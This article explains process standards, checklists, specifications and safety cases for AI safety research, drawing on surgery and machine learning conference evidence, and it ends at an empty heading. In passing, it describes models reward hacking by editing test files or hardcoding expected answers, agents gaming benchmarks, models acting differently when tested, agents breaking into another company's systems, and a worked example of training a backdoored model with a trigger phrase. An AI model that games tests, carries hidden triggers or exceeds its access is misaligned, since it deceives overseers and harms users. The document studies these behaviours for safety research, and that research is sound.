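# Process standards and checklists for AI safety research, including code specification and validation

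## What process standards, checklists and specifications are

Process standards for AI safety research are written rules about how researchers carry out and record their work, while product standards set out what a finished system must achieve. For example, a product standard might cap the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot answers. A process standard might require the people measuring that share to write down, before the first test, which requests they will use and who will check the scoring.

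A checklist is a short list of items that someone must confirm at a fixed point before work may continue. A specification states what a program must do, precisely enough that a second person can check the program against it.

Pilots, doctors and the engineers of safety-critical software used process standards and checklists long before AI researchers did. The idea appeared in AI safety as a policy proposal in 2019, and by late 2026 at least one leading laboratory said its models could not move from research into use without a safety review.

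### The terms in one example

Suppose a team wants to know how often a language model cheats on programming tasks by tampering with the tests its code has to pass. A written laboratory rule that every such team must keep complete transcripts and name a second person to review the analysis is a process standard. A list of five items that somebody goes through just before the run, including that the model's machine has no route to the internet, is a checklist. The moment when work stops to go through the checklist is a pause point. OpenAI describes a pause point of this kind for its flagship model, Astra, whose alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) must be evaluated before the company deploys it more broadly to its own staff.

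The team also needs a small program to compute the cheating rate. Its specification might read, "Given a list of at least one transcript, return the share of transcripts in which the model edited a test file." The precondition is that the input list is not empty. The postcondition is that the output equals the number of transcripts with test-file edits divided by the total number of transcripts. Both are in ordinary English here, but the team could also write them as tests, or in a formal language that a computer can check.

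Verification means checking that the code meets its specification. The team might feed the program ten transcripts, three of them with edits to a test file, and confirm that it returns 0.3. More ambitiously, it might prove that the program returns the right number for every possible list. Validation means checking that the specification matches what people wanted. The usual short form of the distinction, which the software engineer Barry Boehm gave in 1984, is that verification means checking whether one is building the product right, and validation whether one is building the right product. The specification in this example is flawed because a model can cheat without touching the test file, for instance by working out which answers the tests expect and writing them straight into its code. The program would meet its specification and still report a rate that is too low. More verification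 would not help, because the error is in the specification. A program can also be wrong when its specification is sound, for instance if it silently drops every transcript that ended in a crash.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. This is the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which Anthropic adopts in its published sketches of safety cases. For the cheating study, the safety case would be a written argument that the run cannot do harm, together with the record of attempts to break out of the test machine, the name of the person watching the run, and the conditions under which that person stops it. A safety case needs a reviewer who can judge whether the argument holds, whereas anyone can see whether a checklist is complete. Anthropic expects that a full safety case could easily run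 to hundreds of pages.

### Why a field would regulate its process

Researchers care how a model was built and studied largely because they cannot measure its safety directly. One obstacle is the number of tests required. If a model fails dangerously in a fraction *q* of the situations it meets, the chance that it passes *n* randomly chosen tests in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 3/*q*. To claim with the usual 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, testers therefore need about three million tests without a single failure. They would also have to draw those tests from the situations the model will encounter, and nobody has a list of those.

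Hendrycks and Mazeika argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) that no real-world system is totally reliable, because of adversaries, rare events and dangers that nobody has thought of. The UK government similarly said in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), its survey of practice at the leading AI companies, that no set of predefined tests is likely to detect every identified risk reliably enough. It recommended that assessors consider expert forecasts and odd findings from exploratory work as well. A capable model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

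Because testing falls short, reviewers ask how the work was done. This is a reasonable second best, but the limits of testing do not show that any particular procedure makes research safer. Each procedure needs its own evidence. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, draws a comparison with ISO 14001, an international standard for how organisations manage their environmental impact. In 2017 it had more than 360,000 certifications in 171 countries, and certification could cost a facility upwards of $100,000. Firms plainly took it seriously, but Cihon concludes that it spread good practice to middling firms without solving the larger environmental problems.

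A second objection is specific to frontier research. Standards normally spread good practice from the leading firms to everyone else. Where the leading firms do not yet know what good practice is, there is little to spread, and a standard written too early may entrench the wrong habits.

Cihon also explains why such rules do not arise by themselves. Firms adopt some standards voluntarily because they benefit from them. Phone manufacturers, for example, use a common protocol because a phone is worth more if it can call other makers' phones. Other standards, such as pollution limits, burden firms to benefit outsiders, so every firm gains by ignoring the rule while its rivals comply. Those standards need enforcement from regulators, customers or public pressure. The ordinary pressure to comply weakens the further an activity is from the market, and basic research is very far from it. Cihon concludes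 that an enforced process standard for research safety is unlikely to develop without a concerted effort by the AI community.

### Origins in other industries

Histories of aviation usually trace the checklist to 30 October 1935. That day, an experienced crew took off from Wright Field in Ohio in Boeing's Model 299, a prototype bomber, with its control surfaces still locked. The aircraft climbed steeply, stalled and crashed. The crew knew how to release the lock but had forgotten to. Pilots responded with short lists of steps to confirm before take-off and landing. Hospitals later adopted checklists for surgery.

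Medicine adopted trial registration because sponsors could leave results they disliked unpublished, or report a different outcome from the one the trial set out to measure. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the investigators had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. Some AI researchers now apply the same idea through preregistration, filing a dated public record of their hypotheses and methods.

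Software engineers contributed the principle that the evidence should grow with the stakes. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that the US body RTCA published in 2011, engineers work out what would happen if the software failed. If the failure could bring down the aircraft, the software belongs to Level A and its developers must meet 71 objectives. If the effect would be minor, it belongs to Level D, with 26 objectives. Software whose failure would not affect safety has no objectives to meet. Tests at Level C must execute every statement in the program, and tests at Level A must also show that each condition inside a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

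IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels, which engineers assign according to how much risk a system must remove. At the strictest level, a system in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. By the arithmetic above, demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 34,000 years of running without a dangerous failure. Engineers who follow the standard therefore also show how they specified, wrote and checked the system. Cihon lists standards for road vehicles and nuclear power plants among those derived from it.

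It is not obvious how much of this applies to AI. Both software standards assume that engineers can write down what the software must do and trace the code back to those requirements. Researchers can do this for the program that computes a model's cheating rate, but not for the model itself, because its behaviour comes from training rather than written instructions. Cihon noted in 2019 that the existing safety standards did not apply directly to cutting-edge research, though he thought new ones could follow their example.

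### How the idea entered AI safety

Cihon's modest prototype was a checklist that researchers would complete before starting their research. It had three headings from DeepMind's safety team: a precise specification, the measures to make the system robust, and the methods of assurance, meaning how people will monitor and control the system. "Specification" here refers to the purpose of an AI system, which is broader than the specification of a program. He imagined building on this with a standard that defines high-risk projects, another that lists the precautions for each level of risk, and later ones that cover certification and monitoring, possibly including real-time monitoring of how researchers use large amounts of computing hardware. He called current practices tentative and incomplete but argued that they were still better than disregarding safety, provided that people did not expect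 too much of them.

Little of that ladder existed in 2022, when Hendrycks and Mazeika published their guide. It applies the idea to individual papers, with a form on which researchers analyse the risks that bear on their own work. On 27 October 2023, days before hosting an international summit on AI safety, the UK government listed nine processes for companies developing the most capable models. Many leading companies had already committed to six of them that July. The listed practices include setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to precautions at each threshold and preparing to pause if the precautions are not in place. The government described the document as a potential menu and made none of it mandatory.

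In 2024 the discussion turned to safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) noted that aviation and nuclear power already rely on them and argued that both self-regulating companies and governments could use them for AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) draws on established safety assurance methods to set out the limitations of the alignment community's approach to safety cases, and reworks one of that community's safety case sketches as a case study.

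In 2026, OpenAI began to describe such documents as a condition of going ahead. In July, AI agents that it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but it called full safety cases an aspiration. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced, and said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. Both papers are the company's own accounts of its rules.

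Cihon favoured international standards bodies, partly because he expected them to have more reach and legitimacy than closed self-regulation. In September, however, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes as self-regulatory and modelled on the US regulator of brokers. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the three companies plan to run the body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027.

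His account of the incentives has held up better. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems (A News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). It argued for common standards by pointing out that its own pause in September had put it at a disadvantage to competitors.

### Bowman's "The Checklist"

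Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, published the well-known essay *The Checklist* in 2024. It gives his best guess at what Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would have to accomplish for the arrival of broadly superhuman AI to go well, which is a different subject from the checklists discussed here. He stressed that nothing in it was a company commitment and that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points.

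The items are goals, grouped into three chapters that follow the capability of the strongest models. In the first, a developer should largely solve the problem of training early human-level systems to behave as intended, build external safeguards that hold even if those systems try to cause harm, and prepare to pause. The last chapter has no items, because Bowman expects that by then the company will have made its most important decisions. An item on a procedural checklist has a yes-or-no answer that one person can find in minutes. Nobody could tick off these goals that way before a run, because experts could argue for years over whether a developer had "largely solved" a problem.

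Bowman's essay discusses Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities. He warns that commitments can be too lax, too strict or too vague, and that too much detail too early commits a developer to "needless costly busywork". He also proposes the LeCun Test, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Under this test, a good policy would still produce safe behaviour, or at least a failure that everyone can see, if another company adopted it as binding and put someone in charge who thinks that worries about advanced AI are mostly nonsense.

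That is a hard test, and it gets harder as the stakes rise. For models with near-human autonomy, Bowman did not expect Anthropic to be able to specify beforehand which tests a system must pass. Anthropic would instead write a safety case and set only high-level criteria for approving it. A sceptic can check a list of yes-or-no items without believing in them, but cannot be relied on to judge a long argument fairly. Bowman therefore thought that widely trusted outside organisations would have to do the judging, and he considered the need for them the most urgent safety problem that Anthropic could not itself address.

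### The order of the work

A research project that adopted all of these procedures would go through roughly the following tasks.

1. A reviewer screens the idea for the harm it could do and sends the riskier proposals to a fuller review.
2. The researchers record their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses, with a date, before they collect data.
3. Somebody clears the run to start, after confirming that the evaluation environment (the computers, network settings, tools and instructions within which the team tests the model) is as it should be. For a dangerous run, this is where a safety case belongs.
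4. The researchers specify what each important piece of code must do.
5. They validate the specification, by checking that it says what they meant.
6. They verify the code against the specification.

The laboratory needs its checklists before any of this begins, since they govern the pause points. The last three tasks also overlap with the earlier ones, because the scoring program and the code that runs the evaluation environment must work before anyone can sensibly clear a run that depends on them.

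## Writing a checklist that researchers will follow

A checklist mainly helps people remember steps they already know. The crew of the Model 299, for example, knew about the control lock but forgot to release it. A checklist helps much less if a team doesn't know about a danger, and hardly at all if the team doesn't want to check for it.

The evidence on checklists is more mixed than their reputation suggests, and nobody seems to have run a trial of them in AI safety research. The existing evidence comes from operating theatres, where researchers counted deaths and complications, and from machine learning conferences, where they mostly counted answers on forms.

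### The design choices

The most studied example is the 19-item surgical checklist that the World Health Organization (WHO) released in 2008. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* lists its three pause points: at the induction of anaesthesia, at the incision, and before the patient leaves the theatre. Each pause comes at a step that is hard to reverse, while the people who could fix a problem are still in the room. For an AI experiment, the equivalent points are probably just before the run starts, before anyone gives the model more access, and before the results leave the team. Machine learning conferences have mostly put their checklists at paper submission, when rerunning experiments is expensive.

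The surgeon Atul Gawande, who led the work on the WHO checklist, describes two kinds of checklist in *The Checklist Manifesto* (2009). With a read-do list, people carry out each item as they read it, like the steps of a recipe. With a do-confirm list, they work from memory and then stop to confirm that they have done everything. Read-do lists suit rare or unfamiliar jobs, such as shutting down an experiment that has gone wrong overnight. Do-confirm lists suit a team that starts similar runs every week, but people tend to confirm what they remember doing, so the person confirming should look at the setting or the log itself.

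Gawande also passes on a rule of thumb from people who write checklists for a living, which is to include five to nine items per pause point. He doesn't present it as an experimental result. The WHO list roughly fits it, with about six items at each pause.

A team is more likely to complete a checklist when it has fewer items to do by hand. Suppose a checklist has 20 items and a careful team does each one 98 percent of the time, independently of the others. The team will do all 20 in about 67 percent of runs (0.98²⁰). If software handles ten of the items and never misses, that rises to about 82 percent (0.98¹⁰), and the number of runs that start with a gap falls from 33 in 100 to 18. To complete the whole list in 95 percent of runs, the team could miss each item only about once in 390 runs if it did all 20 by hand, or about once in 195 if it did ten.

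The 67 percent figure assumes that omissions are independent, which is doubtful because somebody in a hurry may skip half the list. If omissions cluster like this, more than 67 percent of runs would be complete, but the incomplete ones would be missing many items. Software errors cluster even more. A script that reads the wrong firewall setting will pass every run until somebody notices, so a person should occasionally break the condition on purpose to see whether the script catches it.

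A script can take over any item whose answer it can read directly. It can confirm that the code is the version the reviewer approved, that the spending cap is on, or that the machine is saving transcripts, but it can't check whether the reviewer understood the analysis. Items that need judgement should stay with people, who will give them more attention if they aren't mixed in with 15 settings.

Wording matters as much as number. Take an item of a familiar sort: "Risks have been considered." Nothing could make a team answer no to this, since anyone who has read the sentence has, in a way, considered risks. Here is a version that can fail:

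> The run record describes the worst harm this run could plausibly do and the control that prevents it. Someone outside the project tried to defeat that control in the past seven days and could not. The record includes the log of that attempt. If any part is missing, the run does not start.

A team fails this item if it names no harm, names no control, or relies on an old test, or if the attempt succeeded. A script can check the date and whether the log exists, but a person still has to judge whether the recorded harm is the worst one, however the item is worded.

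Published alignment research shows a similar gap between soft and hard requirements. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles and reports a pilot check of ten papers. Nine of them discussed their limitations in substance, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person coded all ten papers, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the share citing any of these extends to 28 percent, so the results are preliminary.

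The WHO advises making a single person responsible for the checklist, often the circulating nurse, rather than the surgeon. That person needs enough authority to stop the work. *Compliance and Effectiveness of WHO Surgical Safety Check list* reports that the most common barrier in earlier studies was resistance from individual team members, particularly the most senior doctors. In a laboratory, the equivalent of the senior doctor is a principal researcher with a deadline. A named person who does not need the run to happen that day should therefore sign the checklist, and everyone should know beforehand that this person can refuse.

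### What happened in surgery

Two large studies of the WHO checklist reached very different results. Haynes and colleagues published the first in 2009, a pilot in eight hospitals. *Acceptance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist among surgical personnel* notes that these hospitals represented a variety of economic circumstances. Urbach and colleagues published the second in 2014, after Ontario, Canada, required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a surgical checklist. Both teams compared patients treated before and after each hospital adopted the checklist.

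| | Haynes and colleagues (2009) | Urbach and colleagues (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Reviews usually quote the first study in relative terms. *Surgical checklists*, for instance, reports a 47 percent cut in mortality and a 36 percent cut in complications. *Degree of Observance of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* gives the fall in complications in absolute terms, as about four patients in every hundred. Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant.

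Chance can't account for the gap. The Ontario confidence interval for the odds of death runs from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not one of 47 percent.

The 2009 study may have exaggerated the effect. It had no control group, so any other improvement in those months would have been credited to the checklist, and staff knew they were being observed. But a later Norwegian trial makes it hard to dismiss the effect altogether. Haugen and colleagues (2015) had surgical specialties in two hospitals start using the checklist in a random order, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent.

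Or perhaps Ontario had less room to improve, since its patients were already dying at half the rate of those in the 2009 study. That may explain part of the difference, but complications also fell at the four richer sites in the 2009 study, from 10.3 to 7.1 percent.

For laboratories, the most important explanation is that many Ontario teams may have ticked the list without using it. Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient safety researcher, argued this in an editorial published with the study. The hospitals' reports of using the checklist in nearly all operations were their own. The study also covered only the first three months after adoption. By contrast, each hospital in the 2009 study had a local team that introduced the list and trained staff. Even there, only 57 percent of patients received all six of the basic safety steps that the researchers tracked, up from 34 percent. If the steps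 were independent, staff would have done each one about 91 percent of the time, well short of the 98 percent in the calculation above.

Scotland's experience fits Leape's account. Its hospitals introduced the checklist as part of a national patient safety programme, and *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a study of admissions from 2000 to 2014 in which the checklist was associated with a 36.6 percent relative fall in surgical mortality. Patients who did not have surgery showed no such trend, which makes a general improvement in Scottish hospitals a less likely cause. The checklist's effect still can't be separated from that of the rest of the programme.

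Training alone doesn't guarantee that a checklist will improve outcomes, though. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American hospital study in which staff received team training, monitoring and coaching. Mortality was 0.9 percent before and 1 percent after, although infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1 to 11.5 percent. In a British orthopaedic unit that used a training video and group sessions, mortality went from 1.9 to 1.6 percent, which was not a significant change. The British study, with 965 patients, was too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

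My reading of the surgical evidence would be too neat if it made implementation the whole story, but the pattern does favour it.

 

Surveys of actual use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, which covers 172 health facilities in Ethiopia, found lower mortality where staff used the list and no significant difference in infections. Well-run facilities are more likely to use checklists, so the list may explain only part of the lower mortality.

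### What happened in machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, required a reproducibility checklist with papers submitted in 2019. Authors answered yes, no or not applicable to items such as "Clearly defined error bars". Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, report that 34 percent of reviewers found the answers useful for evaluating the paper. They had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers and listed the accuracy of authors' answers as an open question.

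*Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) could compare checklist answers with submissions on one item, whether code was supplied. Authors said they had supplied code for 38.8 percent of submissions, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5 percent of those, or 27.7 percent of all submissions. More than a quarter of the yes answers therefore went unconfirmed, on an item that is about as easy to check as any. Reviewers may have overlooked some code that was supplied.

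Magnusson and colleagues analysed 10,405 checklists from four natural language processing conferences. Papers with more yes answers were more likely to be accepted, but those with all yes answers were accepted less often than this trend would suggest, probably because ticking yes throughout was the quickest way to get past the form. Eight of ten items were reported more often than in a sample of 50 papers from before the checklist, but the later figures are self-reported, while the earlier ones come from people reading the papers. Reporting then stayed level for the year the data cover.

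More recent forms were filled out less carefully. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, examined 3,214 checklists from EMNLP 2025, another language processing conference. In the main track, 44.9 percent of the explanations for a no answer were empty or at most ten words long. Word count is a crude measure, since a short explanation can be good. Contradictions are harder to excuse. In 15.5 percent of main-track papers, the checklist had a no for a general question, such as whether the researchers used or created any datasets or software, and then a yes for a question that depended on it. The submission form could have caught all of these automatically. Some researchers also answered the question about risks by pointing to a limitations section that discussed only technical details.

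*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that such a checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because somebody who invented their results could fill it in just as easily. Having an AI model check the answers against the paper doesn't remove this problem. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024), Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors a GPT-4 tool that compared their answers to the 15 NeurIPS checklist questions with their papers. Over 70 percent of the authors who answered the follow-up survey found it useful, though 20 of the 52 who described problems complained of inaccuracy. When the researchers had an AI model rewrite the authors' justifications, the tool's assessments became significantly more lenient.

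Running the code is a better test. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit in which authors listed the command that reproduces each table and figure, the expected output and how far the numbers may differ. An AI agent then tried the commands for 133 results in 36 papers. Human reviewers approved 20 of the problems it raised, including missing code and mismatches between code and paper.

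Whether a check succeeded was a poor guide to whether anything was wrong. Of 85 unsuccessful checks, 68 needed no action from the authors, often because the data were private or the code took too long to run, while three of the 48 successful checks did need action. The authors' declarations also affected the agent's judgement. In repeated audits of ten papers, it called for action on 58 percent of results when it had the completed checklist and 72 percent when the checklist was blank. The declarations may have cleared up misunderstandings, as Dong and colleagues suggest. Given Goldberg and colleagues' result, they may also have sometimes led the agent to drop a valid complaint. Dong and colleagues had people decide whether to raise and close issues, which seems right.

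### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Some checklists help researchers find faults in the work itself. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) provides one for agentic benchmarks, which are sets of tasks, such as fixing software or changing a flight booking, that researchers use to score AI agents. The first part covers task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. The second covers outcome validity, meaning that the scoring gives a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. The third covers how the benchmark's developers report results and known flaws.

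Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. Some of the faults were large:

- In the airline section of τ-bench, which tests customer service agents, 38 percent of the tasks were deliberately impossible, and the scoring counted an unchanged database as success. An agent that did nothing scored 38 percent and beat one built on GPT-4o.
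- In SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100 percent without solving any task.
- KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shapes or memory layouts. It overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- OSWorld erred the other way. Websites had changed since its release, and it underestimated one agent by 28 points on its browser tasks.

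The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which measures whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. In one attack, the agent makes a database pause with a SLEEP command. The scoring checked for the word "SLEEP" in the database log, so an agent could pass without the command running. Fixing this and other flaws reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. An error that large could change a judgement about whether a model is dangerous.

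These results are more convincing than the conference surveys because the team ran experiments to confirm the faults. They don't show that using the checklist helps developers build better benchmarks. The team drew up the list partly from known faults in popular benchmarks, so it was likely to find faults in popular benchmarks. The list has more than 40 items, many of which take real investigation, so it is closer to an audit guide than to something a team could run through at a pause point. A few items would transfer well. For example, a team could use a script to test "An agent that does nothing scores zero" in minutes, and τ-bench would have failed that test.

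### Whether checklists turn into ritual

Critics of checklists expect people to tick boxes without thinking, and they can cite both Ontario and EMNLP as examples. Even supporters worry about this. In *New AI checklists address complexity and accountability* (Bushaus, 2020), Rob Claxton of the telecoms company BT, who led work on a set of AI checklists for an industry body, says that a list used only to check compliance becomes a way to threaten people.

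Support for the usual remedies is uneven. Training has the strongest support, from the 2009 hospitals and perhaps Scotland, but the smaller trained sites show that it doesn't always work. Training should explain why each step is there. For example, the WHO list has everyone in the operating theatre introduce themselves, and Claxton explains that people who have already spoken find it easier to work together when something goes wrong. A team that doesn't know this will probably treat the introductions as a formality and skip them or mumble through them.

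Local adaptation is popular but has less evidence behind it. Claxton recommends it, and the WHO encourages hospitals to modify its list. Items that don't fit seem to waste people's time. In Magnusson and colleagues' data, authors in linguistic theory and cognitive modelling answered "not applicable" to about a third of the items, far more than average. But a team that can edit its own list can also delete an item that keeps delaying its work. A laboratory could let teams add items freely but require someone outside the team to approve removals.

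The results of enforcement depend on what the organisation enforces. Ontario enforced reporting and got reports. Dong and colleagues' conference kept papers out of its proceedings until the authors had dealt with the problems, and reviewers eventually closed all 20, although full reproduction remained unverified in some cases. For a laboratory, this suggests using software that will not start a run without the containment test log, rather than setting a target for completed forms. People under pressure will still look for the easiest way to satisfy any rule. *Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes another tool hospitals have for this, a rating scale with which an observer scores how well a team carries out the checklist. A laboratory could do the same by having somebody sit in on a few pause points each month.

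## Screening a project before it begins

Hazard screening is a short first review to decide how much further review a project needs. It works best before the team has settled on its data and methods, while the plan is still easy to change. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, from a report for the US Department of Defense, that engineers make about 75 percent of safety-critical decisions early in a system's development.

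University ethics boards mostly don't screen AI research. In the United States, institutional review boards protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, they "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021) that many boards therefore decline to review AI research that has no human subjects, however much harm the results could do.

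Bernstein and colleagues set up the Ethics and Society Review at Stanford University. Researchers who apply to the university's AI institute for a grant must also describe the risks their project poses to society, and they get the money only after a faculty panel finishes its review.

### The procedure

The team first describes the project so that an outsider can follow it. The description covers what the team will build or train, what the result will be able to do, where it will run, who will have access and what the team plans to publish.

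The team then lists the ways the project could do harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a rough formula for risk, Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability, in which the multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact. A chemical company can cut the risk from a leak by using less dangerous chemicals, building its plant far from towns or giving its workers protective clothing. Likewise, a team that trains a risky model can choose a milder behaviour, keep the model away from people and networks, or strengthen the systems it might damage.

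Researchers can list a risk without dealing with it. In some of Stanford's early statements, they named a possible harm and then argued that it was unlikely, so the board changed the form to require them to also say what they would do about it.

The answers put the project in a tier. AI safety research doesn't seem to have agreed tiers, so these are only a sketch:

| Tier | Projects | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
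| Low | Nobody outside would be much worse off if the model or the results got out | One colleague from another team |
| Medium | A leak or misuse could hurt people, and known controls would prevent it | A named reviewer who knows the hazard |
| High | The harm could be widespread or permanent, or nobody can say how bad it could be | A panel with outside members |

Unknown hazards belong in the high tier, because otherwise a team could earn a light review by not looking very hard.

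The reviewer should not work on the project. Stanford assigns each proposal to at least two panel members, one who knows the broad field and one with a different background. It keeps their first comments anonymous so that criticism doesn't damage relations between colleagues.

Finally, the reviewer records a decision to proceed, proceed with conditions or stop, with the date and the reasons. The record should also list the facts the decision relies on, so that everyone knows which changes would reopen the decision. A high-tier project that goes ahead would still need a safety case before its run starts.

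### The 2022 question sheet

The form Hendrycks and Mazeika published in 2022 is a useful source of screening questions. They wrote it to help researchers analyse how a paper affects existential risk, meaning the risk of permanently curtailing humanity's long-term potential. Seven of its 15 questions need a written answer, and the other eight are checkboxes where a tick usually counts against the work.

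1. How should the work reduce existential risk? Researchers sketch the case, ideally with the likely objections and what would change their minds.
2. Which hazards does it affect directly? Examples include deception and hidden functions in a model.
3. Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? Better monitoring tools and a stronger safety culture count here, because accidents in complex systems rarely have a single cause.
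4. In what future scenario could it prevent a sudden, large loss of life? Some research is beneficial without having any such scenario.
5. Tick if the findings rest on strong theoretical assumptions, depend heavily on the training settings or come only from tasks and models well behind the leading edge. Fragile results are less likely to influence how people build AI.
6. Tick if no practical system could plausibly do the task much better than people. A future human-level AI might then solve the problem without this research.
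7. Tick if the approach depends on handcrafted features, expert supervision or human reliability. People make mistakes, so such an approach will too. (Screening itself would earn a tick here.)
8. Tick if the approach costs a lot in capability or economic value. Companies under competitive pressure would probably drop it unless a regulator required it.
9. How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
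10. How could it speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer? Researchers have to argue against their own project.
11. Tick if it advances a task that capabilities researchers usually work on.
12. Tick if it helps with general goals. The list is long and includes prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning and helpfulness.
13. Tick if general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do at the task.
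14. Tick if the safety gain comes along with, or as a result of, a gain in capabilities.
15. What else is uncertain or needs explaining?

Questions 9 to 14 are included because a team can raise a model's score on a safety test by making the model more capable in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this side effect on general capabilities a capabilities externality. A more capable model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage, so the higher score doesn't show that people are safer. In one of their examples, a team can make a model more truthful by improving its general accuracy, which is a capability gain, or by making it more honest about what it already believes.

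One recommendation is to measure a project's effects on both safety and general capabilities. For instance, a team that builds a detector for unusual images would report how well the detector works and whether the method improves the model's accuracy on ordinary images. At screening, the team has no results yet, so it can only predict these effects and commit to measuring them.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require such models, and that the rest of the field will improve capabilities anyway. Their reply is a good reason to prefer one project over another, but a weaker reason to stop a project. Box 12 is so broad that it would apply to much useful safety work, so a reviewer should treat a tick there as a reason to ask more questions. This is consistent with the form's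 warning that no single answer is decisive.

The form has a bigger gap as a screening tool, because most of its questions concern whether the research is worth doing and only question 10 asks directly about harm it could cause. The form has no tiers, no reviewer and no decision. Researchers also fill it in themselves, and the guide's five completed examples show how lenient they can be with their own work. Two of the five cover papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote. In one of those, about text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally, the answer to question 10 includes an admission that the team made a language model generate text more efficiently. Box 12 lists efficiency, but it was left empty on the grounds that other tools already offered similar speedups. In the example for a paper on power-seeking AI, the answer to question 10 is "N/A". Both judgements may be right,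 but somebody outside the team should make them.

### A model trained to hide a behaviour

Suppose a team wants to test detectors for hidden behaviours, often called trojans. It plans to train a small open model to act normally until a trigger phrase appears in the prompt. One of the completed forms in the 2022 guide covers Neural Cleanse, a method for finding and removing trojans. That form helps with several of the team's answers.

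| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Project | Train 20 copies of a one-billion-parameter open model to end each answer with the word "marigold" after a trigger phrase. Mix them with 20 ordinary copies and see which ones three detectors flag. |
| Benefit | Better ways to find hidden functions before a developer releases a model. |
| Why it might not help | A planted behaviour may differ from one that arises by itself in an advanced model. |
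| Effect on capabilities | None expected. The team will compare scores on a standard test before and after training. |
| Possible misuse | Somebody could use the training method to hide something worse, but similar methods are already public. |
| Worst result of a leak | A user sees a strange word. |
| Access | The models have no tools or internet connection. Only the team can download them. |
| Tier and reviewer | Low. A researcher from another team reviews it. |
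| Decision | Proceed. The team returns for a new review if the hidden behaviour, the model or the access changes. |

The most important fact is what the model does after the trigger. If a colleague found "marigold" too easy to detect, the team might decide that the model should instead put a security flaw into any code it writes. The model and the detectors would be the same, but a leaked copy could now harm anyone who used it to write software. This change would move the project to the medium tier, and the reviewer would let it proceed only with conditions. The team might have to keep the copies in a restricted store, label each one as deliberately compromised and delete them all by a fixed date.

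If the team then wanted to post unlabelled copies on a public website to test whether detectors would find them in realistic conditions, the reviewer should stop the project because strangers would bear the risk without having agreed to it.

All eight boxes on the 2022 form could stay the same across these three versions of the plan. The decision changes because of the entries on leaks and access, and the form has no question about either.

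The reviewer could also ask whether a safer design would teach the team the same thing. The model could insert a call to a made-up function that does nothing, which is harder to spot than "marigold" and still harmless. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend this sort of simplification because, they argue, researchers make faster progress on small versions of a future problem than on versions with every realistic detail.

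### Other designs

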